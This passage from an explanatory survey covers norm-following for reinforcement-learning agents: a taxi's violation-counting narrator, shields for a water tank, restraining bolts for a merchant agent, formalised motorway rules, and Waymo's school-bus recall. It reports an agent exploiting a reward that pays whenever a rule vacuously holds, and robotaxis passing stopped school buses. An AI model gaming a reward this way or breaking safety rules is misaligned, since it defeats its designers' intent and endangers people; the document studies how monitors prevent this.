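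An exception, by contrast, removes the duty. In a variant of the example, a cottage by the sea may have a fence, so its owner breaks no ban and can paint the fence any colour. The taxi's emergency permission is such an exception. During a hurricane, the solver derives neither the duty to be at the destination nor the duty to head there.

### Counting violations for each direction

At each step, the labeller lists the facts that would hold if the taxi took a given action, and deolingo computes an answer set Ans(a) for each available action a. The narrator then counts violations:

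Viol(a) = number of p with O(p) in Ans(a) but p not in Ans(a) + number of p with both F(p) and p in Ans(a)

Out of the actions A(s) available in situation s, it keeps those with the fewest violations:

A_N(s) = the actions a in A(s) for which Viol(a) is smallest

Missing data can make the count too high or too low. The narrator counts an unfulfilled duty if the labeller fails to report that the taxi has reached the shelter, but counts nothing if the labeller fails to report that the taxi has done something forbidden.

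Neufeld and van Berkel demonstrate the explanations on a conflict between duties. During a hurricane, a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel, but the taxi goes west, towards the shelter. For this example they remove the emergency permission, so the taxi has a duty to go to each place. Neither place is one step away, and going north leads towards the hotel but not the shelter.

| Duty | West | East | North |
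|---|---|---|---|
| Be in a safe place | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Head towards a safe place | Fulfilled | Broken | Broken |
| Be at the destination | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Head towards the destination | Broken | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Violations | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An action that led towards neither place would break all four duties, so the filter would remove it. West, east and north break the same number of duties. The emergency permission would remove the two duties about the destination, leaving one violation for west and two each for east and north, so the count alone would be enough to select west.

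### Ranking the tie by values

The older supervisor would have left a tie to the learned policy. When several actions tie and each breaks at least one norm, the narrator can narrow the choice by comparing the values that the actions oppose. The designer assigns a value to each norm and ranks the values. Here the duties about safe places promote Safety, the duties about the destination promote Duty, and Safety ranks above Duty. A second logic program works out which values each action opposes and selects an action that opposes Duty but not Safety over one that opposes Safety. West is the only such action, so the narrator passes only west to the policy.

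The rule that Neufeld and van Berkel print for Safety does not fit this result. It marks an action as opposing Safety if the action breaks the duty to be in a safe place. All three actions, including west, break that duty, so the printed rule cannot separate them. The reported result follows if the rule instead tests for a breach of the duty to head towards a safe place.

A more serious limitation is that the narrator uses the ranking of values only after the filter has counted the broken duties. Suppose the hotel is one step to the east and the shelter is several steps to the west, still without the emergency permission. Going east fulfils the duty to be at the destination, and the duty to head there doesn't arise. East therefore breaks only the two safety duties, while west still breaks three. The filter would keep only east, so the narrator would never use the ranking and the taxi would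 drive away from the shelter in a hurricane. For the same reason, the car from the earlier example would still hit the pedestrian. A designer who wants safety to come first in every case has to write an exception such as the emergency permission.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier system that applies its ranking first. Each rule has a weight and a priority. Rules of equal priority can be traded off by weight, but no number of lower-priority rules can justify breaking a higher-priority one. If the taxi's safety duties had the higher priority, it would turn west even with the hotel next door, because going west breaks one of them and going east breaks two. The drawback is that the slightest breach of a high-priority rule outweighs any number of serious breaches of lower-priority ones.

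### The two tiers of the explanation

The passenger's complaint is a contrastive question about why the taxi went west rather than east. Norm conflicts prompt questions of this kind. In *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, van Berkel and Straßer (2024) set out to answer one of them, which is why someone has one duty despite another that seems to conflict with it. Neufeld and van Berkel base the narrator's answer on a two-tier model from a theory of argument that Ralph Johnson published in 2000.

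For each action, the internal tier lists the relevant reasons: brute facts from the labeller, institutional facts that follow from "counts as" norms, the obligations in force, and the number of violations. For the action "west", the brute facts include that the taxi is heading towards safety, the institutional facts include that there is an emergency, the obligations include being in a safe place, and there are three violations. Someone who disputes the answer can see whether they disagree about the weather, about whether a hurricane is an emergency, or about what an emergency requires.

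The external tier shows why the reasons for the other actions do not prevail. It first traces the norms that applied. For west, the trace has two branches. In the first, the hurricane means there is an emergency, so the taxi has a duty to be in a safe place. Because that duty is unfulfilled, the taxi must head towards a safe place, which it does by driving towards the shelter. In the second, the passenger on board gives the taxi a duty to be at the destination. That duty is also unfulfilled, so the taxi must head there, and going west breaks this rule. The tier then ranks the actions by the values they promote or oppose. East and north promote Duty but oppose Safety, so the taxi should avoid them. West opposes Duty but promotes Safety, so the taxi should take it.

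These sentences come from short English annotations written by the author of each norm, not from a language model. A tool called xclingo arranges the annotations of the norms that applied into a tree, so the tree's structure follows the actual derivation. The wording, however, depends on the author, because the annotations are comments that play no part in the reasoning. If someone changed a norm and forgot to update its annotation, the narrator would enforce the new norm but still describe the old one.

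In the abstract of *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel call the explanations understandable, but they did not test them on people. Kasenberg and colleagues asked people to judge their system's answers, which scored higher than simpler variants on intelligibility, people's understanding of the agent, and trust in its ability to follow norms.

### What the norms cost the taxi

Neufeld and van Berkel trained an agent for 2 million steps, then tested it over 100 episodes with the narrator and 100 without. These figures are for tests with the full set of norms, including the emergency permission.

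| | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Violations per episode: be in a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Violations per episode: head towards a safe place | 6.97 | 0.0 |
| Violations per episode: be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Violations per episode: head towards the destination | 0.39 | 0.0 |

The filter prevented the violations that could be avoided within a single step. Violations of both "head towards" duties fell to zero, because some available action always led towards whichever place the taxi had to reach. The emergency permission helped by preventing the two duties from applying at once. Violations of the duty to be in a safe place fell only from 10.01 to 7.98, because the taxi breaks that duty at every step of the drive to the shelter.

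Neufeld and van Berkel attribute the lost deliveries to waiting. The taxi sometimes stayed in a safe place so long that the episode ended before it could pick up or drop off the passenger. Some loss was to be expected because the norms require the taxi to wait out a hurricane, but a longer time limit might have allowed more of these journeys to finish.

They give no reason for the increase from 2.66 to 6.24 violations of the duty to be at the destination, but the way the norm works suggests one. While a passenger is on board and there is no emergency, each step that leaves the taxi short of the destination adds a violation, whichever way the taxi drives. A taxi that takes its passenger to a shelter may have further to go once the emergency is over, which adds violations. The narrator cannot account for this because it compares only the violations that each action would cause at the current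 step. Total violations still fell by 29%, from 20.03 to 14.22 per episode.

### What the report leaves unexplained

Neufeld and van Berkel distinguish the question of why the agent did A rather than B from the question of why it should do A rather than B. The narrator's report answers the second question. In the hurricane example, it also answers the first, because the rules and the ranking left the policy only one action.

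The norms usually leave the taxi more than one action to choose from, and its report, like the Pac-Man supervisor's log, then doesn't explain the choice. If the shelter lies to the south-west, going west and going south may both lead towards it and break the same norms, so the taxi chooses between them using its learned values. A passenger who asked why it went west rather than south would get two identical lists of violations.

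The gap is wider if the narrator only penalises actions outside A_N(s) during training, because the trained taxi can still choose one. The report would correctly show that a better action was available, but not why the taxi didn't choose it, which an engineer would need to know to fix the fault.

Neufeld and van Berkel acknowledge that they have tried the narrator only in this small environment and that its explanations do not cover time. An agent may learn to break a norm now to avoid more violations later. For example, a taxi that ignored the shelter for two steps to finish a delivery might break fewer norms overall than one that made the detour. The narrator would report two steps in the wrong direction but not the reason for them. Neufeld and van Berkel propose comparing the numbers of violations that the agent has learned to predict for different courses of action.

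Kasenberg and colleagues already explain whole sequences of actions. Their simulated robot shops for a person who wants glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. When the person asks why it did not leave with both, it describes how it would have done so, by picking up both and paying only for the watch. It adds that leaving with the unpaid glasses would have been worse than leaving without the watch. To construct this alternative, the robot needs an exact model of what each action leads to, and the explanation assumes that it planned the best possible sequence. The taxi learned by trial and error and has no such model.

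*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) offers a suitable language for norms about time, combining the logic behind deolingo with a temporal logic. But someone must also decide how much a future violation matters. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) calls it debatable whether an agent should treat later violations as less wrong than immediate ones. The alternative is to average violations over an unlimited future, but then any temporary violation counts for nothing.

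## Norms about sequences of actions: shields and temporal rules

The Pac-Man supervisor and the taxi's narrator both check one step at a time, so either can permit an action after which every continuation breaks a rule. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to slow down well before the edge, while it is still breaking no rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce the shield, a program that blocks any action that could make a later violation unavoidable.

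The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned policy, trained to save energy, opens and closes the inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

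Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the policy opens the valve. With full inflow and no outflow, the level is 97 after one second and 99 after two. No rule has been broken by then, so a one-step monitor would have permitted the opening. In the third second, however, the valve must either stay open, which raises the level to 101 and floods the tank, or close too early.

### Solving the tank as a game

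Alshiekh and colleagues write the rules in linear temporal logic, a temporal logic in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Half of the valve rule reads:

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. Software translates such a formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one step at a time. Here, the states record the valve's setting and how much longer the valve must keep it. Closing the valve too early leads to an error state.

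A second automaton, called the abstraction, is a coarse model of the tank. It specifies which changes in the water level are possible, but not their probabilities. The level can rise by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and fall by 0 to 1 litre per second when it is closed.

The two automata together define a game. One player sets the valve, and the other, the environment, picks any flows that the abstraction allows. The first player wins if no rule is ever broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the first player can win whatever the environment does. An algorithm finds this region by starting with every state in which no rule is broken, then repeatedly deleting states from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, until nothing changes.

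The tank example is simple enough to solve by hand. The rule automaton treats levels below 1 litre and above 99 litres as unsafe. An open valve that is free to close is safe even at 99 litres, because closing it stops the rise. If the valve must stay open for one more second, the level could rise by 2 litres, so the maximum safe level is 97. Each further second lowers that maximum by 2. For a closed valve, each second it must stay closed raises the minimum safe level by 1.

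| Seconds the valve must hold its setting | Safe levels, valve open | Safe levels, valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| 1 | 1 to 97 | 2 to 99 |
| 2 | 1 to 95 | 3 to 99 |
| 3 (switching now) | 1 to 93 | 4 to 99 |

The shield therefore lets the policy open the valve only at 93 litres or less and close it only at 4 or more. Between these limits, the policy can switch the valve whenever the three seconds are over. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits for their game of 602 states.

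A shield can limit the actions available to the policy before it chooses, as the Pac-Man supervisor does, or check the chosen action afterwards and replace it only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement suits a policy that is already trained, because the policy needs no information about the shield. If the policy is still learning, the designer must decide whether to penalise it for the action that was replaced or give it the reward that followed the replacement. With either choice, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

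In the tests, an unshielded simulated car learning to drive round a block was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shielded player never broke either rule and scored about the same as the unshielded one. In the tank test, both versions found the best policy, but the shielded one found it sooner.

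### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The proof does not cover this case, because the game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system.

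Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, but this too is relative to the abstraction. If nobody in a building ever draws more than a fifth of a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still prevent it. A more cautious abstraction protects against more surprises but also blocks more good actions. They name the need for an abstraction of the environment as the main downside of their method. A hospital can check a recommendation against its protocol using only the facts of the case, but to shield a whole course of treatment, it would also have to write down how patients can respond.

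Like the Pac-Man supervisor, the shield depends on correct labels. In *Seaquest* the policy's only input was the screen, but the researchers took the labels for the submarine's depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator.

### Which temporal rules a monitor can decide

The third condition is that the rule the shield enforces must be a safety specification. This means that any trace that breaks the rule does so within finitely many steps, after which no continuation can repair it. If the rule is that the tank must never overflow, for example, nothing that happens after an overflow can undo the violation.

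No finite trace can refute the rule "the valve must eventually open", because however long the valve has stayed closed, it may still open later. A monitor only ever has a finite trace, so it can never detect a violation. A shield can't enforce the rule by blocking unsafe actions either. Keeping the valve closed for one more second never makes the rule impossible to fulfil, so the policy could put off opening it forever.

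| Rule | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The level always stays below 100 | Yes | No |
| The valve opens at some point | No | Yes |
| The valve opens within ten seconds | Yes | Yes |
| The valve opens again and again, for ever | No | No |

Adding a deadline turns the second rule into the third, which a monitor can always decide eventually. But someone has to choose the deadline, and if it is too tight, the monitor will report delays that don't matter. The other remedy is to check the rule when the trace ends. The taxi's episodes last at most 200 steps, so a passenger still on board at the end of one has not been delivered.

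### Shielding in 2025 and 2026

Shielding has become a research field of its own. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) review its guarantees and drawbacks in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in the general computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

Size remains an obstacle because a shield's states are combinations of rule states and abstraction states, so the number of rule states is multiplied by the number of abstraction states. Two tanks that share a pump can't be treated separately, so they would need roughly 600 × 600 = 360,000 states, and three would need more than 200 million. Some shields stay small because the abstraction can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule. The *Seaquest* shield ignored most of what was on the screen, and the car's shield, which used only the sides on which a wall was near, took two seconds to compute. Leaving out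 irrelevant details helps less when the rule concerns many interacting things, as traffic rules do.

The game also assumes the worst case, so if every action carries some tiny chance of an accident, there is no winning region. Probabilistic shields instead limit the chance of reaching an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) describes a version, presented as scalable, that keeps its guarantee in training as well as in use. The designer must know the safety dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead towards danger. Robots add a further problem because their positions and movements vary continuously instead of falling into a few hundred states. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2025) therefore uses rules over continuous states and actions.

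A shield can also be hard to read. People can understand the tank's rules, but the limit of 93 litres isn't in them because it is computed. For a larger game, the computation may produce a table that nobody can check by eye. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) address this in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* with decision trees that show which actions the shield allows in a situation and why it rules out the others. In their experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

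### Norms that the agent cannot always keep

A shield needs a rule that the system can always keep. If the system must get to market and the only road crosses forbidden ground, the starting point lies outside the winning region and no shield exists. Often a system cannot keep every norm, but people still want it to break as few as possible.

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, studies this with a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore on the way to a market and cannot turn back. Bandits attack in the dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by giving up the goods. A "pacifist" norm base forbids entering these areas and requires the merchant to negotiate if attacked. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area but can avoid the second, which lies on the more profitable route.

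With the fixed penalty of −1 from Neufeld's earlier work, which is the same for one broken norm as for two, the merchant fought in the first area and kept the goods. Neufeld's remedy, violation counting, chooses an action in three stages:

1. Keep the actions with the best long-run norm estimate.
2. Of these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Of these, take the action with the highest expected reward.

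The merchant now negotiated in the first area and gave up the goods, because fighting would have broken two norms and negotiating broke only one. It avoided the second area. Neufeld then changed the map so that avoiding the second area would force the merchant through two other areas. The merchant then entered the second area, accepting one violation to prevent two. A filter that always chose the fewest violations at the current step would have taken the longer route and committed two violations.

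Neufeld proves that this policy minimises the expected number of violations, but the proof counts the steps at which the merchant breaks any norm, not the norms broken. One step that breaks five norms therefore counts for less than two steps that break one each. The proof also gives later violations less weight. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, for example, two violations seven and eight steps away weigh 0.48 + 0.43 = 0.91, less than a single violation now. With that factor, a merchant would avoid the nearer area even if that meant entering the two extra areas seven and eight steps later, and would break more norms in total.

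In the same work, Neufeld speeds up the checks by running the theorem prover beforehand on every combination of relevant labels and actions, instead of at every step, and storing the number of violations in a table. Building the table took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds, compared with 4,542 when the prover ran throughout, so the table saves time overall after about 330 episodes. However, its size doubles with each additional label, and 20 labels give about a million combinations for each action. Neither the prover nor the table can handle norms with deadlines, because both check only the current situation and action.

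### Restraining bolts

Restraining bolts, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, add the missing memory. They are named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Each rule becomes an automaton that runs alongside the learner, and the learner receives the automaton's state as part of its input. The reward can then depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the merchant has visited the market since leaving home. The rules use a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces, so each rule is either satisfied or violated when the episode ends.

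The original restraining bolt gives the agent a reward r for every step at which the rule holds. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show that this can fail because a rule of the form "if there is a tree, do not cut it" also holds where there is no tree, so the merchant can collect the reward without doing anything useful.

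In their example, the merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers, and the rule forbids taking wood. The wood is worth 50 points now and 100 points six steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, obedience pays only if

r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.14

But the merchant can also stay in the dangerous area and keep trying, unsuccessfully, to escape. It eventually loses 50 points, but it lasts five steps longer than on the way to market and earns r at each step. Going to market is better only if r < 59.99. No value of r satisfies both conditions, so the merchant will either take the wood or stay in the dangerous area.

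Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore punish violations instead, so time spent where the rule doesn't apply earns nothing. In the same example, any penalty above 103.14 would make obeying the rule more rewarding than breaking it, and no upper limit conflicts with this minimum. A permission works as an exception by adding a reward that cancels the penalty. The automaton also resets after each violation, since otherwise a merchant who had entered one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the next.

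They trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes on each of three norm bases:

| Norm base | Penalties and rewards | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, give up the goods | −5 and −120 | Gives up the goods in the first area, avoids the second |
| Take no wood, unless carrying none | −100, cancelled by +100 | Takes wood once |
| Reach the market before sunset | −50 | Takes a shorter, less profitable route |

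The earlier supervisor could not handle the last norm, because whether the merchant is late depends on the whole journey. The results come from demonstrations on one small map, and the researchers found the penalties by trial and error. With a penalty of −5 for entering danger, a richer forest beyond the second area might have led the merchant to enter that area.

Their later version, the ordered normative restraining bolt, computes the penalties from a ranking of the norms. As Neufeld and Ciabattoni explain in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an agent that learns optimal behaviour will then break the norms as little as possible, giving priority to higher-ranked ones. In one test, the agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. It entered a dangerous area once, because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start,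 but did not take a second, profitable shortcut through danger. The guarantee does not cover an agent whose training stops short of the optimum, whereas a shield protects the agent as soon as training begins.

### Planning around a norm that arrives late

Retraining a policy takes time, and a new norm may have to apply at once. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) therefore leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a planner. At each step, an answer set program searches for the next k actions with the lowest total penalty for violations, and it uses the policy's own ranking of actions to stay close to what the policy would have done. The plan has to work however the environment behaves. For example, a plan for Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts has to work whichever way they move.

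The limit k is small because planning without a limit on length would be far too slow. However, a planner with a short limit can miss a violation. In the tank example, a planner that looked three seconds ahead would not open the valve at 95 litres, but one that looked only two seconds ahead would predict a level of 99 litres and detect no violation.

Adam and Eiter first tested the method on a game in which an agent crosses a grid and kills any plant or frog it steps on. They trained the policy only to reach its target quickly and added the ban on killing afterwards. On grids of 100 by 100 cells with 1,000 plants, the policy alone killed 11.2 plants per run. Planning one step ahead reduced this to 6.0 and planning six steps ahead to 2.7, at about 0.4 seconds of computation per step.

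Frogs move, so the planner has to consider every path they might take. On grids with 250 plants and 250 frogs, the policy killed 6.8 living things per run. Planning six steps ahead within three cells of the agent reduced this to 1.5, but each step took 1.4 seconds. Widening the view to five cells required almost a minute of preparation and 6.5 seconds per step, and did not reduce deaths further.

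Adam and Eiter note that planning one step ahead in Pac-Man amounts to using the original supervisor. They played 1,000 games for each setting in a large maze with four ghosts, with Pac-Man forbidden to eat any of them.

| Planning, with a view of five cells | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 81% |
| One step | 0.09 | 78% |
| Six steps | 0.03 | 88% |

Planning one step ahead prevented most violations. Planning further ahead prevented two thirds of the remaining violations and raised the win rate by ten points, a difference too large to be due to chance. Average planning time stayed within 54 milliseconds.

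The last test used a simulated network router that could store 18 items. The new norms prohibited keeping news for more than 10 time steps and discarding government content less than 20 steps old. Over five scenarios, planning three steps ahead reduced violations of the first norm from 5,290 to 370 and of the second from 287 to 88, while the number of requests the router could answer from its store fell only from 25 to 24. All 88 remaining violations of the second norm came from one scenario, in which so much government content arrived that it filled the store and the router had to discard some early.

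## Traffic law as a test of automated driving

The researchers who built the monitors for Pac-Man, the taxi and the merchant could word their norms to suit a program, but legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers and for the police and courts that judge them. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) notes that an automated car's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations, whereas the law uses vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance". A monitor needs constitutive norms to connect the two, and someone has to supply the numbers in those norms.

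### From statute to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) translated traffic rules for German motorways into logical formulas. They drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They extracted each rule from the legal sources, restated it precisely in ordinary language, defined the terms it needed, and combined the terms into a formula. Lawyers can check the ordinary-language version without reading any logic.

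The duty to keep a safe distance comes from § 4(1) of the StVO. In the English version given in *SanDRA* (2025), which applies the rule to a driving planner based on a language model, the distance to the vehicle ahead "must generally be large enough" for a driver to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The restatement requires the car to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane, so that it avoids a collision even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the automated car has a fixed time to restore it, which Maierhofer and colleagues set at three seconds. The word "generally" in the statute leaves room for many exceptions, but a program can apply only those that someone has listed, and the only one listed in this rule is for cut-ins.

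They write the rule in metric temporal logic, a temporal logic whose operators can carry time limits. With the terms put into words, it reads:

G((same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] cut-in begins) → safe distance kept)

G again means "at every step", and O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". The labeller works out each term from the recorded positions. For example, another vehicle is ahead if its rear bumper is further along the road than the automated car's front bumper. If a van cuts in ten metres ahead, the rule does not apply to it for the first three seconds. If the gap is still too short after that, the monitor reports a violation.

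### Computing the safe distance

The remaining term, "safe distance kept", requires a calculation. The gap must be larger than

d = v_f² / (2b_f) − v_l² / (2b_l) + v_f × t

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the follower and the leader, b_f and b_l are how hard each can brake, and t is the follower's reaction time. A car that brakes from speed v at rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The follower also travels v_f × t before it starts to brake. The formula subtracts the leader's braking distance because the leader keeps moving forward while it brakes, which gives the follower more road.

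Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leader at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower's reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s². The follower covers 15 metres before braking and another 900/16 = 56.25 metres while braking, and the leader needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore 15 + 56.25 − 25 = 46.25 metres.

This calculation compares only the points where the two cars come to rest. This is enough if the front car brakes at least as hard as the one behind. Otherwise the cars could collide while both are still moving, even though their calculated stopping points are a safe distance apart. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the front car can always brake harder.

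The statute specifies neither the reaction time nor the braking rates, yet they can decide the verdict. Here are four sets of assumptions for the same two cars, driving 50 metres apart:

| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Safe distance | Verdict at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 35.0 m | Complies |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 46.3 m | Complies |
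| 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 61.3 m | Violates |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 80.0 m | Violates |

The values in the top row, taken from the tests by Maierhofer and colleagues, are lenient. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the required gap is only about 11 metres, which the follower covers in less than 0.4 seconds. That may be defensible for an automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and has excellent brakes on a dry road, but a person who takes a second to react would travel 30 metres before braking.

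### What the monitor found on German motorways

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their monitor mainly on highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drone. They evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
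| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores are weak evidence about the drivers, because the situations those rules are meant to catch did not occur in the recordings. The scores show only that the monitor raised no false alarms for those rules.

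More than a third of vehicles failed the distance rule even with its lenient values, so a monitor that assumed human reaction times would have reported more. But a vehicle that is too close for a single moment counts as violating the rule for the whole recording. The definition of "same lane" may also have added violations, because it applies as soon as two vehicles share part of a lane. A car that pulls out to overtake a lorry therefore counts as following the lorry until the car has completely left the lane. A car travelling at 30 m/s behind a lorry at 22 m/s must keep a gap of about 31 metres, and many drivers are closer than that when they pull out.

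Fewer than 2% of vehicles broke more than one rule, since the separate violation rates add up to 65.27% and 63.44% of vehicles broke at least one. One plausible reason for this small overlap is that drivers stuck close behind another car have little opportunity to speed.

A yes-or-no verdict also does not distinguish a gap that is half a metre too short from dangerous tailgating. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), other researchers have used signal temporal logic to measure the degree to which a rule is satisfied. For the third row of the earlier table, a monitor using this logic could report that the gap is 11.3 metres too short. This would help readers of the reports find the serious cases, but the figure still depends on the assumed reaction time and braking.

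Because the monitor uses only a vehicle's path, it can check both human drivers and any planning software. Maierhofer and colleagues tested one further rule on a scenario from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmarks for driving planners. The rule forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to enter it from an access ramp. One of the three vehicles broke it. *SanDRA* rewrites the safe-distance rule in the same finite-trace logic as restraining bolts, so that the rule can constrain a planner's decisions before the car acts on them. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

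### When a driver must cross a solid line

A car complies with the motorway rules only if it follows every one of them, which is sometimes impossible. If a child runs into the road and the car has no time to stop, the only way to avoid a collision may be to cross a solid line. A monitor that does not rank the rules would report a violation whichever option the car chose.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to rank the rules. The company nuTonomy used this method on its self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule has a measure of how badly a possible outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. One outcome is better than another if, for every rule it violates more badly, it violates a higher-ranked rule less badly.

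For the car and the child, a simple rulebook might contain three rules, with these invented measurements:

| Rule, in order of priority | Brake in lane | Cross the line for 2 seconds | Cross the line for 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions (speed of impact) | 5 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Stay on your side of a solid line (time across it) | 0 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| Signal before moving across (signals omitted) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

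Braking in the lane does best on the two lower rules but worst on the highest-ranked rule, so the car crosses the line. It chooses the two-second manoeuvre because that breaks the solid-line rule less. Ranking the rules avoids the mistake that counting norms, as the Pac-Man supervisor does, would cause here. The measurements also matter when every option ends in a collision, because the car can then choose the one with the lowest impact speed.

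The designer does not have to rank every pair of rules. But leaving two rules unranked relative to each other may present the car with two outcomes, neither better than the other, and it will then need another way to choose. The car must also predict the outcomes that the rulebook ranks. If it wrongly predicts a collision, it will cross the line unnecessarily, however well the rules are ranked.

### Robotaxis that passed school buses

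The American rule on school buses is much more exact than the duty to keep a safe distance, so a monitor could apply it without choosing a reaction time or a braking rate. All 50 states require vehicles to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports. Texas law also requires drivers to remain stopped. Yet driverless taxis operated by Waymo repeatedly drove past such buses in 2025 and 2026.

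People outside the company found many of the violations. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, showed a video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason.

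The news from Atlanta led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own buses. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had not reported anything. The cameras are part of a programme to catch any driver who passes a stopped bus. Software picks out possible violations, a contractor's staff discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police make the final decision and post a citation to the vehicle's owner. The programme works as a monitor, with people doing part of the labeller's work. It needed no access to Waymo's software, but it could detect a violation only after the car had passed the bus.

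In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's own monitoring had also recorded a case on 22 September. The company explains the fault in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software had features to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software determined that a car stopped for a bus might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, the car could drive on to clear the way.

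These features already existed, but they caused the fault only after a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. In some encounters with school buses, the software then determined that the car was in the way. In rulebook terms, it ranked getting out of the way above staying still for the children. That error did no harm until the predictions changed, so tests of the older version might well have missed it.

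Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that it no longer prioritises moving out of the way when a bus has its signals on. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked the fault to 12 citations from 25 September to 14 November and reported no collisions.

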